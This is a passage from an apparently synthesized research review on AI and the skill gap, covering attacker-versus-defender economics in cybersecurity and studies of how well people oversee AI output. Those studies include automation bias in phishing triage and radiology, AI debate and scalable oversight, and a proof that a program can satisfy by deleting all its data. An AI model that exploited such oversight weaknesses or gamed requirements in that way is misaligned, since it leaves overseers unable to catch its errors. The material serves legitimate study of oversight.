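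If Schneier is right, skilled people are less likely than others to attack, and the increase would instead be more than 161-fold. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches people how to treat poisonings also teaches them a moral code. People who get the ability from AI skip that training and never join a professional community with rules.

Schneier gives no data for this, and the explanation may instead be that people who want to do harm lack the patience for years of training, or that their teachers do not pass them. AI would weaken that barrier too, so it hardly matters here which explanation is right. A bigger problem with Schneier's comparison to medicine is that many people teach themselves to hack, so the lost protection may be smaller than the comparison implies.

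### Money and arrest

Guo and colleagues describe an attacker's decision with a simple model. If p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful attack and C its cost, a profit-seeking attacker strikes when

p × V > C

Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of success, and the company would pay $50,000 if it succeeded. The attack is worth $5,000 on average, so nobody launches it if it takes $8,000 of a skilled person's time. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack is profitable even if it succeeds only 1% of the time.

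The company's defences have not changed in this example. It was safe because attacking it didn't pay. Murphy and Stone think many organisations are in this position, and call them "trailing-edge" because they use old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

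However, attackers' profits are a poor guide to the harm they cause. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. Guo and colleagues assume for simplicity in their model that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, though they acknowledge that victims often lose more. Cheap attacks could therefore do enormous damage while earning attackers very little.

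The risk of arrest makes attacks less attractive. Investigators identify attackers partly through their reused code, working hours and file-naming habits. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide some of these clues, at least until defenders develop new methods. But people who use a commercial AI service leave records with the company that runs it, which can ban them or help investigators. Attackers can avoid this by running an open model, which anyone can download. Beginners may not know how to do so safely, and they may give themselves away in ways unrelated to hacking, such as by boasting.

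### When every task has to go right

Narrower skill gaps could also help defenders a great deal. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an organisation has to do 20 tasks correctly to keep attackers out, and inexperienced staff do each one correctly 90% of the time. They get all 20 right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI raises their success rate to 97% per task, they get all 20 right 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

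This model puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a single mistake lets the attacker in. In practice, an attacker often has to complete several more steps after getting in, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that each step gives the defender a chance to notice. Because both facts apply to the same attack, neither settles which side AI will help more.

Even a large improvement in defence may not reduce the number of break-ins if attackers also make more attempts. Suppose attackers make one attempt on each of 1,000 organisations. About 880 attempts succeed before the defenders get AI, and about 460 succeed afterwards. If AI also doubles the number of organisations attacked, about 910 succeed, which is more than at the start. A tenfold increase in attempts cancels a tenfold fall in the chance of success, since 1,000 attempts at 5% and 10,000 attempts at 0.5% both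 produce 50 break-ins.

Repeated attacks on the same organisation are different, because if it has done all 20 tasks correctly, it makes no difference whether ten people attack it or ten thousand. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay similarly argues that defences which stop one unskilled attacker will stop them all. That is roughly true of attackers who use the same tool against a lasting weakness, such as a server that nobody has updated.

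More attackers are most dangerous where defence depends on people never slipping up, because each attempt is another chance to catch someone in a momentary lapse. If an employee has a 1% chance of falling for each fake email, and the emails are independent, the employee has a 63% chance of falling for at least one of 100.

One neglected task, which could easily be installing updates, can also undo much of the benefit. If AI raises the success rate on 19 of the 20 tasks to 97% but leaves the other at 50%, the organisation gets everything right only 28% of the time.

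### Do defenders gain later?

Defenders often know what to do but take a long time to do it. The US National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can shorten many of an attacker's tasks, such as finding flaws and deceiving people. Checking alerts and installing updates are harder to shorten, because teams have to coordinate and avoid breaking the systems they protect. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though it says there is plenty of scope for defensive agents.

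This is partly because attackers can tolerate more errors than defenders. Guo and colleagues point out that attackers can rerun a failed attack, while defenders must check that an AI-written fix is correct before they install it. Similarly, in the trial of penetration testers, AI caused extra work mainly for people who had to respect limits and produce reliable reports. An AI that is right 95% of the time may therefore be useful to attackers sooner than to defenders, even if it is equally good at both jobs.

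The break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows that skill is sometimes a minor part of the delay. In March 2017 the makers of a program Equifax used disclosed a serious flaw in it, and the government warned Equifax. Staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later.

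Auditors had told Equifax years before the break-in to automate its updates and keep a complete inventory of its systems, but it had not done so. A chatbot that helped junior analysts work like senior ones would probably have made little difference. An agent that kept the inventory and checked every system might have prevented the break-in, if the company had been willing to use it that way.

Faster attacks affect some slow defenders more than others. Suppose attackers need 21 days to turn the details of a flaw into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day. An organisation that installs updates after 14 days used to be safe but is now exposed for 13 days. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. A hospital that slow was already exposed for 450 days, and its exposure rises only to 470 days.

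Faster attacks may therefore hurt reasonably careful organisations most, while the slowest organisations suffer mainly because more people attack them. This qualifies Murphy and Stone's focus on trailing-edge organisations, although they also warn that matching today's best defenders will not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says defenders already have only days to fix some flaws after disclosure. By December 2026 the NCSC was advising organisations to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

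### Finding the flaws first

The best case for defenders is that AI could help them remove flaws before attackers find them. Murphy and Stone describe a theory by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when both sides invest more. At low levels of investment, attackers benefit, because defenders have probably missed any flaw an attacker finds. At high levels, defenders benefit, because a program has a limited number of flaws and defenders can find nearly all of them.

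Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one, and their searches are independent. The defender fixes every flaw it finds before anyone attacks. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes nothing |
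|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |

Equal improvements for both sides first help the attacker and then the defender. This could explain why many experts expect AI to favour attack at first and defence later. The right-hand column describes an organisation that never installs the fixes, for which better AI only makes things worse.

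Software makers appear to be finding flaws much faster. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it before release. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

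Defenders can share the benefits of this work. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected, even those with no security staff. Attackers share tools too, and Guo and colleagues list many defensive tools that attackers can reuse, from flaw-finders to programs that install updates automatically. But a fix has an advantage over a shared attack tool because, once installed, it stops every attacker from using that flaw.

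The calculation leaves out several things that would help attackers. Software keeps changing, so the supply of flaws may never run out. Lohn expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complicated ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can add flaws to widely used programs. If AI creates flaws as fast as it finds them, defenders may not win even in the long run.

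It also matters whether the two sides find the same flaws. Guo and colleagues suggest that, because AI output is partly random, attackers may find flaws that defenders miss even when defenders search harder. *Beyond Automation* gives some reason to expect the opposite, since its penetration testers all used one model, which tended to lead them along the same paths. A software maker that ran that model first might find most of what a novice using it would find later. It would be less well protected against an expert or someone with a different model.

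Finding more flaws also creates more work. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to fix flaws that AI has uncovered. He attributed the growing risk to "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" using AI tools. Skilled attackers can gain from AI even if novices do not.

AI-assisted defence may mainly benefit organisations that are already well defended. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that the largest organisations have the most to gain from automated defence, and that security companies with data from many clients can train the best defensive models. AI could therefore narrow the gap between a junior and a senior analyst while widening the gap between a bank and a small clinic. Security companies could help the clinic catch up by selling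 their tools cheaply, but the clinic would still have to install and use them.

### What experts expect

Lohn's review found nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can recover from a break-in. They also outnumber attackers, who need time and have to get past every layer of defence. Attackers can choose whom to attack, when and for what purpose, and need only one success. They also benefit because defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems working.

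None of the eighteen arguments is mainly about skill, but AI could change some of them by making skill less scarce. If many more people can attack, defenders may no longer outnumber attackers by as much. If agents work faster than people, attacks will take less time. AI does much less to change attackers' ability to choose their targets or defenders' control of their own networks. Lohn considers 48 further features of cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

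Experts who give an overall answer mostly expect attackers to gain first. Guo and colleagues argue that AI will probably benefit attackers more in the short term. They think the balance could gradually shift towards defenders as AI helps them write and check fixes, and as they build software that is secure by design.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found a similar pattern when it surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, and more than 80% thought it was very likely to improve every kind of defence they were asked about. The institute concluded that the bottleneck was deploying defences widely, "not the technology itself".

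The National Academies also expect attackers to benefit in the near term, but think AI could eventually favour defenders if investment and coordination continue. A policy brief from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, similarly says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the work that now overwhelms defenders, and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

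This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. These experts draw on many of the same arguments, and the National Academies note that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyberattacks and defence. *Cybersecurity AI* concludes from its contest between agents, which neither side clearly won, that an advantage for attackers is not inevitable. But defending one system in a contest is easier than getting thousands of organisations to update theirs.

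### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks became a bigger part of the evidence in late 2026. On 3 November, Horne warned that Britain might face "an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. By then, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency's announcement included no figure.

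The two statements may describe different things, though they seem to conflict. The earlier one concerned the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the attacks reported later did not depend on new flaws. Martin reports that the attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with agent software originally built for authorised security testing. Investigators reportedly linked one such program, Artex, to an attack on the European Commission.

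The NCSC said these tools gave attackers no capability beyond those a typical attacker would already have. This suggests that the tools mainly changed attackers' speed, costs and persistence rather than what they could do. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. But the tools could still add a lot to a beginner's abilities, so the NCSC's statement does not rule out that the skill gap narrowed.

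The NCSC also believes that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. In the 20-task model, organisations that do everything correctly stay safe, and the extra attackers find the ones that don't. This suggests that defenders could do well, but many may not, since only about a third of British businesses had a policy of updating their systems within two weeks. The NCSC's message became more urgent on 1 December, after two models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in AI has changed the risks for every organisation.

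Counts of attacks can't show whether AI has made novices more capable. Suppose the number of attacks rises from 1,000 to 5,000. The same 100 skilled attackers might each have gone from 10 attacks to 50, or 400 beginners making 10 attacks each might have joined them. In the first case, the skill gap hasn't narrowed. The count could also rise because victims report more attacks, or because investigators have become better at recognising AI. And if agents make far more attempts, reports of attempted attacks can rise while the number of successful ones stays the same.

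AI companies can see more of what individual attackers do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware and users sought help with every stage of an attack. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration", meaning how well they organise AI to carry out an attack, rather than in technical skill.

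This is the most direct real-world evidence that technical skill matters less, but it covers only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its models. It leaves out careful users whom Anthropic missed and everyone using open models. An account's history also doesn't show what its owner could have done without AI, so it can't distinguish a beginner whom AI has made dangerous from an expert who now has AI run the commands.

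Orchestration may also be a separate skill. In the university hacking contest, people with more AI practice had much more success with the assistant. Needing this skill could stop some beginners from mounting attacks for a while, even if they no longer need to know how to hack. But this protection is uncertain, because agents increasingly do the orchestration too.

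## Can less skilled people check AI output with AI help?

AI help usually makes people more accurate when they check AI output, mainly because the AI is usually right. When it is wrong, people can do worse than they would alone. Less experienced doctors are especially likely to follow the AI, but experience made no detectable difference among programmers who reviewed AI-written checks on code.

An overseer has to notice when a report is bad, which is a different task from a novice using AI to write a good one. If AI narrowed the skill gap in checking as much as it did in the Argentine business task, companies could use less skilled overseers, and experts would matter less.

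Average accuracy is a poor measure of checking. If an AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer who approves everything is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. The most useful experiments therefore include wrong answers on purpose and count how many people catch them. These experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have caught the error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine did not flag, which are both forms of this bias.

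### The phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested both forms on 167 professional security analysts. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. Employees report emails that look suspicious, and analysts sort the malicious ones from the harmless majority. Microsoft has built an agent that judges the reported emails before analysts do.

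Each analyst sorted 25 real emails. Bono randomly chose 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. Another 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know that AI was involved, and 52 saw them in random order with no AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one harmless email that the agent appeared to have flagged and one malicious email that it appeared to have cleared. To make each false verdict plausible, he used the reasons the agent had given for a similar email. He also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's warnings and 95% of its all-clears were right.

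| | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails the agent flagged: caught | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless emails the agent cleared: judged harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless emails the agent wrongly flagged: judged malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious emails the agent wrongly cleared: missed | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the 6-point difference in the third row has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly −13 to 25 points. The verdicts may have made analysts somewhat more likely to accept false alarms, but the trial was too small to tell.

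The gain in the second row and the harm in the fourth have the same cause. The agent gave the same verdict to every email it cleared, so the verdict could only make analysts less suspicious of all of them. Of the 20 cleared emails in each queue, 19 were harmless and one was an attack. An average analyst raised 2.7 false alarms on these emails instead of 6.7 but missed 0.46 attacks instead of 0.17, or about 14 fewer false alarms for each extra missed attack.

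### Should people review what the agent clears?

Analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, assuming they look only at the emails it flags and it makes no mistakes. The figure falls to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious, the agent misses a fifth of those, and a fifth of its warnings are wrong. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent clears rather than from reading its verdicts and reasons.

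Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent clears, because reviewing them takes time and reviewers mostly agree with the agent anyway. Microsoft's product already works this way. Whether this is wise depends on how many attacks the agent misses. If analysts would react the same way to a better or worse agent, the trial's percentages imply the following.

| Malicious emails the agent flags | Caught by analysts without AI | Caught by analysts who see verdicts and review everything | Caught by analysts who review only flagged emails |
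|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 71% | 44% |
| 80% | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| 95% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |

Reviewing the emails an agent has cleared adds little if the agent is very good. But if it misses a fifth of the attacks, skipping that review lets through another 11% of all attacks. The agent's verdicts help analysts catch more attacks only if the agent flags more than about 83% of attacks. Even then they may not help, since the improvement from 82% to 88% of attacks caught could be due to chance.

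Analysts who see only flagged emails can correct the agent's false alarms, but they never see the attacks it misses, so they would not notice if attackers learned to write emails that it clears. To address this, a company could give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the agent's verdicts. In the trial, analysts without AI caught 83% of the wrongly cleared attacks. They also judged 35% of the harmless cleared emails to be malicious, so someone more skilled would have to settle the disputed cases.

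Bono did not break down the results on the agent's mistakes by experience, so the trial does not show whether those mistakes misled novices more than experts. Overall, analysts in their first year caught a share of malicious emails 8 to 9 percentage points higher than others did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their time on this work. Practice at the task may therefore matter more than seniority.

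### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments compare checkers of different skill levels more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next.

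| Share of cases judged correctly | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| X-rays: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| X-rays: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Reports: trainees in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Reports: trainees in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The least and most experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart when the AI's advice was right and 26 points apart when it was wrong. Among the trainees, the gap grew from 13 points to 44. A hospital that judged its staff by their results with a mostly accurate AI could easily conclude that beginners check it as well as veterans do. These figures do not include anyone working without AI, so we cannot calculate skill compression from them.

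The experienced radiologists in the older study did much worse with wrong advice than the senior trainees in the newer one. One possible reason is that the radiologists trusted the AI more. In the older study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and only 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the newer one, about half of the estimates were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points, and the senior trainees typically rated their confidence in the wrong ones at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior trainees. Experts may find it much harder to stay alert to errors from an AI that is rarely wrong. The newer study also had only ten people in each group.

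Qualified doctors with training in AI can also be misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They scored 84.9% on average when the advice was unaltered and 73.3% when the researchers had put errors into half of it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

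Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin diseases, then showed them an AI's answer with the sources it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

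When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues did not report how often doctors at different experience levels resisted wrong answers.

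Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time when it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. But when the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a gullet disease, found that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was right.

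### Reviewers of code and data analysis

Experience did not detectably help programmers judge LLM-written assertions in Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The researchers showed 86 people, about two-thirds of them professional developers, short programs with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked whether each assertion was right.

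Participants recognised 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both. If half of the assertions are wrong, that is 61.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Explanations did not help, and vague ones made people more confident than no explanation. Neither years of programming nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy, so the study showed no skill gap for AI to narrow.

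People without technical training also struggle to check AI output, even when they expect mistakes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analysis of sales data. They warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best. All ten still missed some of the same serious flaws. Many also missed flaws that needed no technical knowledge to spot. For example, only half noticed that the AI had tested a single price when the task was to find the best one in a range.

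In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed people the AI's work in separate steps. Eight of nine noticed the single price, compared with five of ten before. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With so few participants, these results are only suggestive.

People who notice an error do not always correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted, while wrongly objecting to 10% of the sound ratings. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often where the AI was wrong (21%) than where it was right (17%).

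### Evidence, critiques and debates

An overseer is most useful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. It also cites a test of agents in which the top quarter of workers beat the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and the bottom quarter in 27%. The test ranked workers by these same results, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

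Early attempts to help people judge AI were encouraging. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites a finding that critiques written by a model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In a 2022 experiment, people who talked to a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot could alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that experiment in *Confirmation bias* and found that people had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI does not.

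Recchia and colleagues tested people without specialist knowledge on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict may be safer than showing them both. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked non-specialists to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them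 the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the AI.

The evidence stopped helping checkers as they became more practised, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing skill compression in assisted checking, but part of the narrowing in the skill gap would come from practised people losing accuracy.

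In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 non-experts judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the right statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not help.

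Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make people dependable judges. Their accuracy was 57.6%, which may be no better than chance. The percentages imply about 92 participants, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when groups took weighted votes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9 points on claims about COVID-19.

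Neither debate study compared experts with non-experts, so we do not know whether debate narrows the gap between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites research in which every oversight method tested, including debate, worked less well as the AI under review grew stronger.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Optimists about oversight often argue that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If AI output is also much easier to check than to produce, a modestly skilled person can oversee a much more capable system.

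But some answers take as much work to check as to produce. If an AI flags an email, it can point the analyst to a suspicious link, but to check an all-clear, the analyst has to search the whole email again. This may be why the agent's all-clears misled analysts in the phishing trial more than its false alarms did. Likewise, nobody in Virk and Liu's first survey noticed which useful variables the AI had left out of its analysis.

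Plausible errors are another problem. In the experiment with consultants, GPT-4's wrong recommendations were more persuasive than right ones written without AI. Programmers who caught a false assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it, so a checker in a hurry is likely to miss more errors.

Sometimes nobody has a reliable answer to check against. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review in which specialists found errors in 21 of 56 problems from a physics benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on the original benchmark and 88% on the corrected problems, although the two tests also differed in questions and grading. A less skilled overseer who trusted the original score would have underestimated the model.

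An AI helper may miss the same errors as the AI it is checking. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found every textbook bug planted in five short programs, such as a leap-year mistake. But AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of the bugs that require subject knowledge to recognise. In all five reviews of one program, the AI raised a different concern, missed the real bug and declared the program correct. Results varied between models from different companies, so a helper from another company may catch more.

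Even experts use AI help when they reach the limits of their knowledge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist used Claude Code to check an AI's criticism. A criticism seemed right to another, who had not read all the code it concerned.

### Proofs and tests

Computers can do some checking without any human judgement. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it does not matter who wrote the proof or whether the overseer understands it. Tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. If AI delivered more of its work in forms that computers can check, overseers would need less skill to confirm it.

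But someone still has to decide what to prove or test. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, along with a proof that the result is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer meets that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The requirement should also have said that no customer may disappear.

The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were small requirements of this kind, and people caught only half of the wrong ones. One assertion, meant to check a program that lists the items two lists share, wrongly rejected some correct results when an item appeared twice, and only 10% of participants noticed. If AI writes the requirements as well as the program, the overseer has to check the requirements instead.

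Tests can also be unreliable. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests are worse than human-written ones at detecting faults, even when they run and pass. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the published code for verifying one benchmark never ran its checks. AI reviewers had seemed to reject 20.3% of the correct programs, but the figure fell to 5.9% after Farrag fixed the labels showing which programs were correct.

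Security requirements are especially hard to write because they concern what an attacker might do. Biolo and colleagues test patches with attacks that participants have not seen, but someone had to think of those attacks. To prove that a program keeps a file private, someone has to list the ways an intruder might read it. If they miss one, the file can still be exposed even though the proof is valid.

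## Where future expert overseers come from

Experts usually write the requirements that a proof or test checks. Most experts developed their judgement through years of junior work, such as routine code, first drafts and simple security alerts, and AI now does much of that work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that a whole generation could lose the conditions in which people become experts.

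AI assistance could reduce the supply of good overseers in three ways. Working experts could lose skills they stop using, juniors could learn less from tasks they do with AI, and employers could hire fewer juniors. Researchers call the loss of existing skills "deskilling", and some call the failure to develop basic skills during training "never-skilling".

No study has followed people who oversee AI for a living through their careers. The closest evidence comes from programmers and patent lawyers who looked for faults without AI's help. The evidence on doctors and on hiring comes from other kinds of work, so applying it to overseers of AI is an inference.

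### Lost practice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which had introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648).

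The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall in adenoma detection. After the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the experienced ones had done more. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

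| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was detectably better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. But the two studies counted different growths, and six experienced doctors is a small sample.

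Timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring, because overseers who have to notice an AI's mistakes usually still work with AI every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to lose any skill, since it didn't detectably change their results when they used it.

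The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. By the last phase they were about 17 months further into the study, and trainees often improve in that time. An unchanged score could therefore mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

Programmers who check AI-written code report a similar problem. In a survey described in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified such code, but 64.2% named skill degradation as a challenge. One developer who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could check how the project behaved but not its code. The survey recorded respondents' opinions and did not test their skills.

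### Weaker learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the most direct test of how AI affects the skills an overseer needs. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Riva and colleagues, those who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

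The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin chose questions on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code.

Not everyone who used AI did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

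| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
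| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. So we can't assume the others would have scored 69% if told to ask more questions.

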